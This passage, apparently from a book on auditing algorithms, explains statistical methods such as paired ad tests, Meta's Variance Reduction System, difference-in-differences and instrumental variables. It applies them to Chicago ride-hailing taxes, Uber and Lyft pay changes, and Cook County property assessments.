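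LinkedIn tells advertisers the county of the people who saw an ad, but not their gender. Imana and colleagues inferred gender from county using North Carolina's public voter records. They uploaded the names of men from half the state's counties and women from the other half, so that a viewer's county revealed the viewer's gender. They swapped the halves for some tests.

To compare two ads, they calculated

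z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)],

where s₁ and s₂ are the female shares of the two audiences, s is the share in both combined, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of impressions. A z above 1.96 counts as significant. In one LinkedIn test, women received 233 of 474 impressions of the Domino's ad (49.2 per cent) and 232 of 426 for Instacart (54.5 per cent), so z is about 1.6.

That result is not significant, but it doesn't clear LinkedIn, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap runs from about −1 to 12 percentage points. With a tolerance of 5 points, the equivalence rule that Huang and Hooker apply to insurance quotes would return "insufficient information". LinkedIn also withheld the county for over 40 per cent of these impressions. The software pair on the same audience is more reassuring, with shares of 52.7 and 53.1 per cent. The formula treats every impression as a different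 person, and only the platform knows how many people saw an ad twice.

Imana and colleagues repeated the Facebook tests with the objective of reaching as many people as possible, because Facebook might attribute the gaps to the advertiser's original instruction to find people who would act. The gaps shrank but remained significant in seven of nine tests. The advertiser's choice of objective may therefore add to the skew, but it doesn't account for all of it.

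### Behaviour, prediction and A/B tests

People who are equally qualified for two jobs may not be equally interested in them. For example, more women than men may shop through Instacart and click on its ads because they know the name. If so, Facebook's predictions could be accurate. They could also reflect stereotypes in older data, or be poor estimates based on too little data about a group. An auditor running paired ads cannot tell which explanation is right, because the auditor sees who received the ad but not what the platform predicted or how people who didn't receive it would have responded. The explanation matters more for judging a company's defence than for showing a disparity, since accurate predictions would at least serve the advertiser's business.

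A paired audit also misses any skew that both ads share. If LinkedIn had shown every job ad to twice as many men as women, both ads would have had the same share of women and the platform would have passed. The crowding-out that Lambrecht and Tucker describe is one such skew. Holding rival bids fixed isolates the platform's treatment of the ads, but it removes the effect of the auction, just as comparing fares at equal driver supply removes the effect of dispatch. To measure the auction's effect, an auditor has to compare each ad's audience with a baseline, such as the people who were online and eligible at the time. Generally, only the platform can measure that baseline.

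Platforms offer advertisers a tool for comparing ads, called an A/B test. It splits the audience in half at random and allows each half to see only one version. Although the two halves are alike, the people who see one ad may differ from those who see the other, because separate auctions choose the viewers within each half. Marketing researchers call this divergent delivery.

Suppose women click on 2 per cent of the job ads they see and men on 1 per cent, regardless of the picture. The platform shows an ad with a photograph of a woman to an audience that is 70 per cent female, and the same ad with a photograph of a man to an audience that is 30 per cent female. The click rates will be 1.7 and 1.3 per cent. The advertiser will conclude that the first photograph is more persuasive, although the choice of photograph affected only who saw the ad.

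An auditor can report the difference between the audiences as a finding in itself, but cannot use the click rates to determine whether the platform's predictions were fair. That would require the platform to show both versions to people chosen at random, without using its predictions.

### The settlement with Meta

One early attempt at a remedy was to withhold demographic information from the algorithm. Facebook's Lookalike Audiences tool found users similar to those on an advertiser's list. As part of a 2019 settlement with the National Fair Housing Alliance and others, Facebook built a version for housing, job and credit ads that excluded age, gender, zip code and several other fields. Sapiezynski and colleagues gave both versions a list made up only of women. The old tool produced an audience that was 96.1 per cent female, and the new one 91.2 per cent. Other information about users evidently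 revealed their gender almost as well.

The federal government then challenged the outcomes of ad delivery, suing Meta under the Fair Housing Act in June 2022. It alleged that the company's algorithms relied partly on protected characteristics to decide who saw housing ads. Meta settled at once. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's web page on the case, Meta paid $115,054, the maximum civil penalty, gave up the modified Lookalike tool for housing ads and agreed to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS).

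VRS compares two sets of shares. A group's eligible ratio is its share of all the ad impressions that went to the advertiser's chosen audience over the previous 30 days, for any product. Its delivery ratio is its share of the impressions of this particular ad. The variance, which is not the usual statistical quantity, is

½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|,

with the sum taken over the groups. If men and women each have an eligible ratio of 50 per cent and the ad goes 40 per cent to men and 60 per cent to women, the variance is 10 per cent. Meta uses the gender that users report and estimates race from surname and zip code.

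Once an ad is running, VRS repeatedly measures the variance and raises or lowers the ad's bids to bring the delivery ratios closer to the eligible ratios. The component that adjusts the bids receives the latest variance and a numerical summary of the viewer, but not the viewer's race or gender.

*United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc. f/k/a Facebook, Inc.* (2023), a letter from the U.S. Department of Justice to the court, lists the targets the parties agreed on in January 2023. By the end of that year, 91.7 per cent of housing ads with more than 1,000 impressions had to have a variance of at most 10 per cent by sex, and 81.0 per cent had to meet the same limit by estimated race. Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and paid and the department accepted, checked the figures by recalculating them from totals that Meta supplied. It did not have access to Meta's internal data or information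 about costs.

VRS can correct a skew in who sees an ad without identifying the cause. If women see too few housing ads, it can raise the bids for showing them those ads, whether the skew comes from a rival retailer or a poor prediction. But the cause affects how much the remedy costs. An advertiser may spend little to correct a prediction that underrates women's interest, but has to spend money to outbid retailers.

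### Fewer people at a higher price

For their 2025 evaluation, Imana and colleagues ran the same ads with and without VRS, which applies to any ad the advertiser labels as housing. Real housing ads must carry the label, so the researchers used ads for other things, including a hair product, golf and two universities, and labelled one copy of each as housing. To keep the two copies from competing for the same people, they gave each its own random audience of 30,000 North Carolina voters. The copies therefore faced similar but not identical competition from other ads.

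Across 36 pairs, VRS did what the settlement required. The variance by race exceeded 10 per cent in all 18 tests without VRS, but with VRS it was always below 10 per cent, and below 5 per cent in 15 tests. Most of the ads had little gender skew even without VRS. The researchers had to estimate the eligible ratios by averaging across the VRS ads, which may make those ads look closer to the target than they were. The results are still good evidence that, with VRS, ads for very different products reached audiences with nearly the same racial mix.

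Alongside the improvement, the VRS copies on average reached 9.82 per cent fewer people and cost 12.02 per cent more per person reached. In four of six comparisons for the hair product, both groups saw less of the ad. Upturn's *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (2025) also warns that Meta could meet its targets by "leveling down", or reducing the better-served group's access without helping the other group.

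The settlement's measure permits this because it counts impressions, not people. An algorithm that shows an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman has a variance of zero if men and women make up equal shares of the eligible audience. Lambrecht and Tucker found a milder version in their test, where the women who saw the science ad saw it more often than the men did, so impressions understated how many women the ad had missed.

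The targets also give a small ad the same weight as a large one. Imana and colleagues estimated from a sample of political ads that 78.9 per cent of all impressions would go uncorrected if Meta left out the largest 19 per cent of ads, as the target for race would allow. They do not show that Meta did this.

Meta has voluntarily extended VRS to job and credit ads, with much weaker results. When the researchers labelled the hair-product ad as housing, about 43 to 44 per cent of its audience was Black, compared with 55 to 60 per cent under the job and credit labels and 60 to 65 per cent with no label. The test used only one ad on three audiences, but it suggests Meta holds job ads to a looser standard.

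The evaluation also tried giving each demographic group its own share of the budget, which reached more people in every group than VRS did, at a lower cost. However, employers cannot do this themselves. When Lambrecht and Tucker tried to run separate campaigns for men and women, Facebook rejected the ad because its rules against discrimination forbid job ads aimed at one sex. The platform would have to split the budget for employers.

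### Viewers of unknown gender

Any such correction requires knowing which group each viewer belongs to. VRS leaves viewers of unknown gender out of its calculation. Many people search Google without logging in, and Google assigns no gender to some of them. In Lambrecht and Tucker's Google test, 36 per cent of impressions went to women, 51 per cent to men and 13 per cent to people of unknown gender. The female share was therefore between 36 and 49 per cent. Men received more impressions even if every unknown viewer was a woman, but if the gap had been slightly smaller, the data would not have shown which gender received more.

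Corpus and Koenecke worked on this problem with a state agency that advertised help for small businesses on Google and wanted to reach men and women equally. Its ads had gone disproportionately to men. Dividing the budget between a campaign for men and one for women would have excluded everyone whose gender Google had not labelled, and people with little online history tend to be poorer. In early 2025 they tested a split that included users of unknown gender. It reduced the skew and cost less than dividing the whole budget by gender. The agency could target ads by gender because its ads did not fall under the rules for housing, jobs and credit.

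### After court oversight

The settlement and the court's oversight of Meta ran until June 27, 2026. Neither Meta nor the Justice Department appears to have announced whether VRS is still running or still meets the targets. Meta's help page still had special categories for housing, employment and financial ads on September 5, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to company policies. Those categories switch VRS on, but Meta could have kept them while relaxing VRS itself.

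Federal agencies seem unlikely to find out. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2026) says the Justice Department and HUD refused to give it their data on housing discrimination, for the first time since its annual reports began in 1996. But an outsider could repeat the 2025 test by running the same ads with and without the housing label. If the labelled copies no longer converged on the same racial mix, Meta would need to explain why. The original 72 ads had budgets of $20 each, or $1,440 in total.

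## Using rule changes and staggered rollouts

Matched requests and paired ads show how a platform treats different users and messages, but they leave the platform's rules and its market as they are. To measure a replacement effect, an auditor needs to see what happens when the rules or the market change. Companies and governments sometimes make such changes for their own reasons. If a change reaches some people or places first, and the timing is unrelated to the outcome, the auditor has a natural experiment.

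### Changes to the algorithm and changes to the market

A natural experiment can begin with the pricing rule, f, or with market conditions, M.

Suppose the company replaces its pricing rule overnight. The next morning, drivers are still where they were under the old rule, so any change in the gap between Districts A and B comes directly from the new prices. Two months later, drivers and passengers have reacted, and the change in the gap is the full replacement effect of the new rule relative to the old one. It doesn't measure the effect of a third rule that the company never tried.

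Suppose the code stays the same but a train line closes and demand jumps. The auditor can see how prices respond to demand in each district. If the same shortage of drivers adds $1 a mile in A and $0.60 in B, that is targeting. But because the algorithm didn't change, the auditor learns nothing directly about what fares would be under a different one.

Many real changes are harder to classify. A tax on rides first changes the market, but the company may adjust its code in response, and outsiders see only the combined result.

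### Difference-in-differences

On January 6, 2020, Chicago replaced its flat $0.72 tax on ride-hailing trips with one that varied by type of trip. A passenger riding alone owed $1.25, or $3.00 if the trip started or ended downtown on a weekday between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. The tax rose by $2.28 on those downtown trips and by $0.53 on other trips taken alone.

Comparing fares in December and January would overstate the effect, because fares usually dip over the holidays and recover in January. Leccese (2025), in *The Effects of Targeted Platform Taxes*, deals with this by subtracting the change that occurred at the same point in the previous winter:

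effect = (after − before, 2019–20) − (after − before, 2018–19).

This is a difference-in-differences estimate. Leccese's regression version also adjusts for weather and trip distance, and compares trips on the same route at the same hour. Leccese estimates that the tax raised the price of a single downtown ride by 12.3 per cent, from about $19.20 to $21.50. The price of single rides elsewhere rose by 3.25 per cent, or a little over $0.53. When shared rides are included, passengers paid 104 per cent of the tax increase downtown and 124 per cent outside it. Both 95 per cent confidence intervals (93 to 116 and 99 to 149) include 100, so the companies may have passed on exactly the full tax.

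The key assumption is parallel trends, meaning that without the tax, fares would have changed by the same proportion as they did the winter before. An auditor can check this by comparing the two winters week by week before the tax began. If fares were already diverging, the design fails. Leccese found similar trends in the two periods.

That check cannot detect another change that happened at the same time. The City of Chicago (2019) announced that parking meter rates would also rise on January 1, by 50 cents downtown and by $2.50 an hour in the West Loop, and described the increases as consistent with the ride-hailing zone. More expensive parking could lead some people to take an Uber instead, which would raise downtown fares even without the tax.

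Prices for shared rides outside downtown suggest feedback. The tax on these rides fell by $0.07, yet their price rose by about $0.22 on average. The price fell at first and rose only about five weeks later. Leccese suggests that fewer passengers meant lower earnings, so some drivers stopped working and fares rose. This explanation is still a guess because the city's records do not identify drivers.

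To measure the effect on the gap, a disparate-impact audit must also subtract the difference-in-differences estimate for B from the estimate for A. If the tax raised fares by $0.80 in A and $0.60 in B, it widened the gap by $0.20.

### Regression discontinuity in time

A related method looks for a sudden jump on the day of the change. The auditor fits a trend to fares before that date and another to fares after it:

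fare = a + b × After + c × Days + d × (Days × After) + error.

Days counts from the date of the change, After is 1 from that date onward and 0 before it, and b is the jump. The auditor assumes that nothing else would have moved fares abruptly on that date, and tests this by running the same regression on dates when no rule changed. A jump on one of those dates suggests that the method is detecting something other than the effect of a rule change.

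Chicago fails this test because fares also recover after the holidays in years without a new tax. In *Taxing Ride-sharing*, Leccese (2024) therefore estimates the jump on the equivalent Monday, January 7, 2019, and subtracts it from the jump in 2020. The main analysis uses 29 weekdays on each side of the date, and Leccese repeats it with windows of 24 to 34 days to check whether the result depends on the window.

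The jump captures only the immediate response. Leccese cites research on Uber that found the market took about two months to settle after a price increase. An auditor who wants to measure the effect of a new dispatch rule, including where drivers eventually go, would do better with a longer difference-in-differences comparison. The discontinuity is more useful for isolating a change in the price list before the market reacts. Auditors can also look for jumps at thresholds within a pricing rule, such as the point where it rounds a surge up, though these are visible only in company records.

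### Did Chicago's richer areas pay more?

Chicago's tax added $1.75 more to a weekday downtown trip than to other trips. If richer areas had more downtown trips, the tax alone could have raised fares more there. Suppose an analyst compares fares before and after the tax and finds that they rose by $1.97 in high-income areas, $1.83 in middle-income areas and $1.26 in low-income areas (these figures are invented). The analyst could easily interpret this pattern as price discrimination, meaning that the companies charged more where riders could afford it, even if the tax caused the difference.

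How to read the analyst's figures depends on whether "fare" includes the tax. Chicago's records list taxes separately, so an analyst can include them or leave them out. If the analyst left the tax out, the companies raised their own charges by as much as $1.97 on top of it. That would be hard to reconcile with Leccese's estimates. He found that the total price of a single ride rose by about $2.30 downtown, where the tax rose by $2.28, and by almost exactly the amount of the tax increase elsewhere. The analyst's figures would make more sense if they included the tax. If they didn't, the rises would need another explanation, such as the end of the holidays.

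Assume that they do include it, and that the companies passed on exactly the tax and nothing more. Then

average rise = $0.53 + $1.75 × share of trips that pay the downtown surcharge.

The table shows the shares that would produce the analyst's figures without any price discrimination. The last column assumes that fares also rose by $0.30 everywhere as the holidays ended.

| Area | Hypothetical rise | Share of trips paying the surcharge | Share, with a $0.30 seasonal rise |
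|---|---|---|---|
| High income | $1.97 | 82% | 65% |
| Middle income | $1.83 | 74% | 57% |
| Low income | $1.26 | 42% | 25% |

The first set of shares looks too high. According to the City of Chicago, half of all trips began or ended downtown, and the surcharge did not apply at night or on weekends. The second set is more believable, although the $0.30 is only an illustration. Trip mix alone could easily explain the order of the rises, but probably not their size.

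Direct evidence shows that the mix differs by neighbourhood. The city expected nine in ten trips on the South and West Sides to qualify for the lower shared rates and avoid the surcharge. In Leccese's trip counts for the weeks before the tax, 10.6 per cent of single rides from mostly white areas ended in the Loop, the central business district, compared with 6.4 per cent from mostly Black areas. These figures understate travel to the downtown surcharge zone, which extends beyond the Loop.

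Leccese also estimated the price rises by destination and time of day, and they ranged from $0.91 to $2.44 on trips from mostly Black areas and from $0.72 to $2.06 on trips from mostly white ones. *Do Minorities Pay More for Congestion Taxes?* (Leccese, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, gives average rises of $0.97 on trips from mostly Black areas and $0.75 on trips from mostly white ones, equal to 160 and 95 per cent of the tax increase. These figures imply average tax increases of about $0.61 and $0.79, so prices rose more on trips from mostly Black areas even though the tax on those trips rose less.

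Although race and income are different, Chicago's Black and Hispanic areas tend to have lower incomes, so this finding fits poorly with the idea that the companies charged most where people were richest. But for trips to the Loop, Leccese finds that the price increase was about $0.08 larger for each additional $10,000 in an area's median income, after accounting for public transport and car ownership. Other trips showed no significant association.

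Access to trains mattered more. Each additional station per square mile was associated with a price increase that was $0.29 smaller on trips to the Loop. Leccese attributes this to people with few alternatives, who keep riding when prices go up. The companies might have targeted these riders by setting higher prices where alternatives were scarce, or the same rule might have produced higher prices there because demand held up better. Published trip records cannot be used to distinguish between these explanations.

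To test for price discrimination by income, an analyst should subtract the tax from the price of every trip, compare the same routes and hours across both winters, and only then compare rich and poor areas.

### Uber's dynamic pricing in London

In early 2023 Uber changed the algorithm itself. Until then, a London fare depended on the distance and duration of the trip, and Uber kept a fixed share of it, at first 20% and later 25%. Under the new dynamic pricing, the passenger's fare and the driver's pay vary separately with location, time, the likelihood of cancellation and other factors that Uber has not disclosed.

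*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers in the UK between 2016 and 2024. The drivers volunteered records that Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit, had obtained for them under data-protection law. In the year after the change, average hourly pay fell in real terms. A few drivers earned more, but most earned less. Passengers paid higher prices, and drivers spent more of their time waiting for work, which is time Uber does not pay them for. Pay also became harder to predict from similar trips made before the change.

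These are before-and-after comparisons, so

change in pay = effect of dynamic pricing + effect of everything else that changed.

If more people signed up to drive in 2023, for instance, each driver would have waited longer under the old system too. Inflation can lower real pay even if the algorithm stays the same. Data from cities where Uber introduced dynamic pricing later, if there were any, would help remove national trends. The volunteers may also differ from other drivers, since people unhappy with their pay have more reason to give their records to a campaign group.

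The finding on Uber's share of the fare is much less vulnerable. The company's median share rose, and on some trips it took as much as 50 per cent. Under the old rule Uber would have kept 25 per cent whatever the weather, the demand or the number of other drivers. The contract fixed the potential outcome that auditors normally cannot observe, so an auditor can attribute a 50 per cent share to the new rule without a comparison city. Hourly pay has no such benchmark, because it also depends on how long drivers wait.

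Binns and colleagues did not set out to measure a gap between protected groups. An auditor with drivers' demographic details could subtract one group's change in pay from another's. This would remove any influence that affected both groups equally, such as general inflation, but not the effect of a fall in late-night demand if one group did more of the late-night driving.

### Lyft's earnings guarantee

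A staggered rollout provides the comparison group that the London study lacks. In February 2024 Lyft promised drivers in selected large markets at least 70 per cent of what their passengers paid each week, after taxes and other outside fees. It also began showing them how each fare was divided. Three months later it extended both changes to the rest of the country. The same approach works for property valuation when an assessor revalues one area at a time.

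In *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies*, Li, Liu and Sundararajan (2026) used Lyft's records of 47 million rides to compare Los Angeles, which received the changes first, with two neighbouring markets that received them later. Drivers in Los Angeles increased their weekly hours on Lyft by between 8.6 and 33.3 per cent, depending on the model. They also completed more trips and earned more per hour.

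For a fare audit, the most useful finding is that a company's pay rule can change the supply of drivers. Outsiders could not tell from the Chicago data whether Uber's bonuses were related to a shortage of cars. The Lyft study measures part of g, the market's response to the company's decisions. It doesn't measure how fares in one group's neighbourhoods changed relative to another's. However, Li and colleagues report that passenger demand grew mainly in a few very busy areas, and say this may have increased inequality.

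The estimates vary widely because the comparison is difficult. Lyft chose its larger, more urban markets to go first, and trends there may already have been different. To make the groups more alike, Li and colleagues gave extra weight to comparison drivers who resembled those in Los Angeles. They also compared drivers near the border between markets, where traffic and demand should be similar, and separately used the previous year as the control.

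Drivers can cross the border, which can distort the comparison. Suppose the guarantee draws drivers from neighbouring markets, so that hours rise by 10 per cent in Los Angeles and fall by 5 per cent next door. Difference-in-differences gives an effect of 15 per cent, but part of that comes from double-counting the drivers who moved. Auditors can check for this by seeing whether activity in the comparison area falls on the day of the rollout. Preliminary results also suggest that people who drove for several companies responded more strongly, so some of Lyft's additional hours may have come from its rivals. In that case, passengers across the city gained fewer cars than Lyft's figures suggest.

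Later stages of a rollout can also bias a simple regression if the policy's effect grows over time. Suppose the guarantee raises hours by 10 per cent in each market at first, and the effect in Los Angeles grows to 14 per cent by the time the neighbours join. A simple regression may use Los Angeles as a comparison for the neighbours. It would then subtract the 4-point growth in Los Angeles from their 10-point gain, giving an estimated effect of 6 points. The main method that Li and colleagues used avoids this error by comparing each market only with markets that the policy has not yet reached, but none were left once Lyft had extended the guarantee to the whole country.

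The guarantee and the fare breakdown also took effect together. The effect was larger for drivers who had previously received a smaller share of fares, which suggests that the guarantee mattered, but we cannot tell from the rollout alone how much each change contributed. If a company introduced a new pricing rule and a new dispatch rule on the same day, an auditor could likewise estimate their joint effect but could not tell a court which practice caused it.

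### Weather as an instrument

Auditors who want to know how prices respond to demand cannot simply compare busy and quiet periods, because high fares also discourage demand. An instrumental variable gets around this by using only those changes in demand that come from an outside source. Rain is a common choice. If it changes the number of people who want a ride and has no other influence on fares, then

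effect of one more request = (average fare in rain − average fare when dry) / (average requests in rain − average requests when dry).

More generally, the estimate is Cov(Z, Y) / Cov(Z, D), where Z is the instrument, Y the fare and D the demand. The auditor can check directly whether rain changes demand. If it barely does, the denominator is close to zero and the result is unreliable. The other assumption, that rain affects fares only through demand, is harder to defend because rain also slows traffic and some drivers go home.

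Suppose the same pricing rule applies in Districts A and B, and rain brings each district 20 more requests an hour. In B, the average fare rises by $0.50, or $0.025 per additional request. In A, drivers also leave when it rains, which adds another $0.50 and doubles the estimate to $0.05 per additional request. An auditor would conclude that the algorithm reacts twice as strongly to demand in A and report targeting, even though the difference comes from drivers leaving. Comparing travel speeds and driver numbers on wet and dry days could expose the mistake.

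Paithankar, Kockelman and Gurumurthy (2025), in *Ride-Hailing Fares and Demand Interactions*, used rain, temperature and wind as instruments for demand in New York City. They grouped about 9.8 million Uber and Lyft trips from the second half of September 2024 by taxi zone and ten-minute period. A one-standard-deviation rise in demand increased Uber's fare per mile by 9 per cent and Lyft's by 2.2 per cent.

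The study has 495,128 trip observations but very few weather observations. It used daily figures from one station over 15 days, so it treated rainfall as the same in every zone all day. If the wettest day was also the day of a major street closure, the method would have difficulty separating their effects. Hourly readings from several stations over a year would be much better.

The results also raise doubts about the second assumption. An increase of one standard deviation in rainfall *lowered* demand, measured by completed trips as in the Chicago audit, by 17 per cent. (The abstract gives that increase as 3.35 inches, but the unit is probably millimetres.) New Yorkers may stay in when it rains, but the fall could equally mean that fewer drivers were working or that slow traffic limited how many passengers they could take. If so, the weather changed supply as well as demand, and it is not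 a valid instrument for demand alone.

### Finding and vetting a natural experiment

Chicago changed its ride-hailing tax again in January 2025, when it cut the downtown surcharge on single rides from $1.75 to $1.50 but extended it to weekends, according to the City of Chicago's *Transportation Network Provider (TNP) Trip Taxes & Fees*. Uber's *New surcharges mandated by the City of Chicago* explains that the city enlarged the surcharge zone on January 6, 2026. The new area includes Hyde Park, on the South Side, where the Chicago Maroon's *Chicago Expands Rideshare Congestion Zone Fee to Include Hyde Park* reported a $1.50 fee on single rides. An auditor could use the expansion to study whether companies pass on a cost differently across neighbourhoods, in the following steps.

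1. Search tax notices, local laws, transport closures and company announcements for a change with a known date and boundary.
2. Decide whether it altered the algorithm or the market, and name the quantity it can identify. The Hyde Park fee changed the cost of a ride, so it can show how much of that cost passengers bore, but not what the pricing algorithm does to the gap between neighbourhoods.
3. Find out who chose the place and date, and why. If the city picked Hyde Park because ride-hailing was growing unusually fast there, fares might have risen anyway.
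4. List everything else that changed at the same time, including parking charges, driver bonuses and the end of the holidays.
5. Choose a comparison area before looking at the results, and check that its fares moved in parallel with Hyde Park's in earlier months. Repeat the analysis for January 2024, when neither area's surcharge changed, to see whether it finds an effect that cannot be there.
6. Look for drivers or passengers crossing the boundary. Someone who walks two streets to avoid the fee leaves one group of trips and joins the other.
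7. Subtract the tax from each fare, keep routes and times comparable, and report the estimates for several time windows. If the answer changes sign when the window moves by a week, find another natural experiment.

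## Repeating the audit as the market moves

A natural experiment measures what a change did in one place at one time. The same change might have a different effect a year later or in the next suburb because the market is different. Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, is an unusually good place to test this because it introduced one machine-learning system for valuing homes in three areas in three successive years. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) found a large improvement in Chicago but none detectable in the suburbs. The title is a term from medical research for disparities that emerge after a model enters use and can shift even if nobody changes the model.

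### Home values that stay fixed while prices move

Each owner's property-tax bill is proportional to the assessor's estimate of the home's market value. When the home sells, anyone can check that estimate by dividing it by the sale price. A home estimated at $120,000 that sells for $100,000 has an assessment-to-price ratio of 1.2. The tax is fair when all homes have the same ratio. In Cook County, cheaper homes had higher ratios, so their owners paid more tax for each dollar of value.

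Liu measures this with the price slope, which is b in

ln(ratio) = a + b × ln(price).

A slope of zero means the ratio doesn't vary with price. At a slope of −0.43, a home that sells for $543,000 has a ratio about 35 per cent lower than one that sells for $200,000.

The assessor revalues a third of the county each year and carries the old values forward for the rest, so the slope can change between revaluations. Suppose a cheap home is worth $100,000 and assessed at $120,000, while an expensive one is worth $400,000 and assessed at $360,000. The ratios are 1.2 and 0.9, and the slope is about −0.21. If the cheap home then rises in price by 60 per cent and the expensive one by 20 per cent, they are worth $160,000 and $480,000. Both ratios are now 0.75 and the slope is zero, although neither assessment has changed. The owner of the cheap home may pay no less tax than before, but the bill is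 now more in line with what the home is worth.

High assessments on cheap homes can have a disparate impact because homes in Chicago's Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods tend to be cheaper. In 2018 and 2019, ratios were substantially higher in those neighbourhoods. But among homes of the same price, ratios were lower there, probably because the old system pulled each home's value towards its neighbourhood's average. An auditor who controlled for price would have found the opposite of the disparity residents experienced. Price is a mediator here, like driver scarcity in the fare examples.

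### One system in three areas

Until 2018 the county valued homes with a separate linear regression for each township, then adjusted the results by hand without documenting the changes. Applying the same coefficients to every home in a township pulled values towards the middle, which overvalued cheap homes. The new system uses gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees and can fit different patterns in different parts of the market. It also uses much more detailed location data. The county first used it in Chicago in 2021, in the northern suburbs in 2022, and in the southern and western suburbs, which Liu calls the South, in 2023.

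Liu applies difference-in-differences to slopes instead of average ratios:

effect = change in the price slope where the new system arrived − change in the price slope elsewhere over the same quarters.

In regression form, leaving out the terms for neighbourhood racial composition, this is

ln(ratio) = α(township, quarter) + [β(township) + β(quarter) + δ × Reform] × ln(price) + error,

where Reform is 1 for sales in the revalued area after the new values take effect, and δ is the effect. The α terms absorb anything that moves all the ratios in a township together, such as an across-the-board reduction in assessments. The design assumes that without the reform, the slopes in the different areas would have changed in parallel.

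In Chicago, the slope was about −0.43 in 2020 and improved by 0.216 over the next two years, removing half of the disparity. The assessment of the $200,000 home fell by 19.4 per cent relative to that of the $543,000 home, which would save the cheaper home's owner about $660 a year in tax if the whole adjustment went to that home. Owners of expensive homes appeal more often and more successfully, but the improvement was just as large after appeals.

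The sample has 176,567 sales, but only three areas could receive the reform separately. Liu's preferred inference, a wild cluster bootstrap, treats each area as one cluster and gives a p-value of 0.029. Without the terms for racial composition, the effect is 0.186 and the p-value is 0.083. Another test assigns the reform to each area in turn and counts how often the estimate is as large as Chicago's. Its p-value is one in three, the lowest possible with three areas. The timing is more persuasive, because the slope jumped in the first quarter of the new values, whereas the same administration's revaluations in 2019 and 2020, which used an earlier method, had moved it by only 0.00 and 0.05.

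The estimated effect was 0.04 in the northern suburbs and −0.01 in the South, each with a standard error of 0.03. In a direct comparison, Chicago's estimated effect was 0.238 higher than the South's, but the p-value was 0.11 under the preferred inference.

Liu also applies the old and new values to the same sales, which shows how much the slope moved before each revaluation:

| Revaluation | Old values, when new | Old values, on sales in the revaluation year | New values, on the same sales |
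|---|---|---|---|
| South 2020 (earlier method) | −0.46 | −0.38 | −0.36 |
| Chicago 2021 | −0.44 | −0.39 | −0.20 |
| North 2022 | −0.23 | −0.23 | −0.21 |
| South 2023 | −0.36 | −0.39 | −0.43 |
| Chicago 2024 | −0.20 | −0.26 | −0.29 |
| North 2025 | −0.21 | −0.30 | −0.19 |

Only the prices and the mix of homes sold changed between the first two columns, and only the assessments changed between the last two.

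The northern suburbs show why a single audit is not enough. An auditor in 2022 would have concluded that the new system made little difference there. Over the next three years, market changes made the old values less fair, and in 2025 the same system reversed that decline in fairness. Liu's difference-in-differences estimate for the 2025 revaluation is 0.105, with a standard error of 0.028 (clustered by township, which probably overstates the precision).

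Accuracy is just as easy to misjudge. Chicago's mean absolute error, the average percentage by which assessments missed sale prices in either direction, fell from 40.0 per cent for the 2018 values to 28.0 per cent for the 2021 values, but the two figures use sales from different years. When both sets of values are compared with 2021 sales, the error is 35.3 per cent for the old values and 27.9 per cent for the new ones, so about 4.7 points of the apparent 12-point gain arose without the new system. In the cheapest fifth of neighbourhoods, the old values' error fell from 86 to 50 per cent as the sales changed, and the new values lowered it to 44 per cent.

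### Why the South did not improve

The South had started out as unequal as Chicago. But between 2017 and 2022, prices in its cheapest fifth of neighbourhoods nearly doubled, while those in the most expensive fifth rose by about a quarter. The price slope moved from −0.46 to −0.38 by 2020, while the 2017 values were still in force. By 2023, the part of the slope that reflects differences between neighbourhoods, rather than between homes in the same neighbourhood, had disappeared. A revaluation discards the old values and starts again, so the new system could not remove a distortion that price changes had already removed.

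The boom then ended in the cheapest neighbourhoods, where repeat sales of the same homes show prices rising by 24 per cent in 2021 and 19 per cent in 2022 but only 4 per cent in 2023. Prices in the most expensive neighbourhoods rose by 6 per cent that year. The new system valued each neighbourhood at about the level its prices had reached, which was too high where prices had been rising fastest. In Chicago the cheap neighbourhoods kept gaining on the rest, so the same system undervalued them, which made the slope look better.

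If the parallel-slopes assumption holds, Liu identifies the effect of the Chicago reform as a whole, but not of its separate parts. The 2021 package included a one-off adjustment that pushed each fifth of a township's predicted values towards an accurate median, which flattens the slope by design. Chicago's 2024 values were produced without that adjustment and kept about 70% of the flattening, so the adjustment was not essential, but nobody outside the assessor's office can calculate how much it contributed to the 2021 gain. Liu measures the drift in the South and the overvaluation of its fast-rising neighbourhoods directly from sales. It is reasonable to infer that these caused the reform to fail there, but Liu has only a few deployments to compare.

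The weakest part concerns accuracy. The South's error was 26.7 per cent for both the 2020 and the 2023 values, and Liu suggests that a flexible model may follow recent trends too closely and become less accurate when they end. To test this, Liu built a boosted-tree model and a simple regression from the assessor's archived data. The boosted-tree model was slightly more accurate in three of the four years from 2019 to 2022 but less accurate in 2023, when its error was 26.6 per cent and the regression's was 25.9 per cent. Neither is the county's model, and the 2023 difference disappeared when the models predicted prices on the date of each sale instead of on January 1.

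The two figures of 26.7 per cent also come from different years' sales. On 2023 sales, the old values had an error of 36.4 per cent and the new ones 26.6 per cent, a bigger improvement than Chicago's. Most of the improvement was in expensive neighbourhoods. The error fell by 12 percentage points in the top fifth and by less than 3 in the bottom fifth. The revaluation made the South's assessments more accurate but not more equal, which seems at odds with Liu's view that fairness gains follow from accuracy gains.

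An auditor should not expect the slope to reach zero. Two identical homes, both assessed at $200,000, might sell for $180,000 and $220,000 because one seller was in a hurry. Their ratios are 1.11 and 0.91, so the cheaper sale looks over-assessed even though the assessor made no mistake. Changes in the slope are therefore more informative than its level.

### Algorithms that learn at different speeds

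The Cook County model does nothing between revaluations. An advertising algorithm learns continuously, and it learns faster about some groups than others.

In *Apparent Algorithmic Discrimination and Real-Time Algorithmic Learning in Digital Search Advertising*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2024) ran the same ad for government jobs in 865 Google campaigns, each aimed at people who searched for a particular full name. Half the first names were typical of Black Americans and half of white Americans. After six weeks, Google still considered 22 per cent of the Black-name campaigns eligible to run, compared with 11 per cent of the white-name campaigns.

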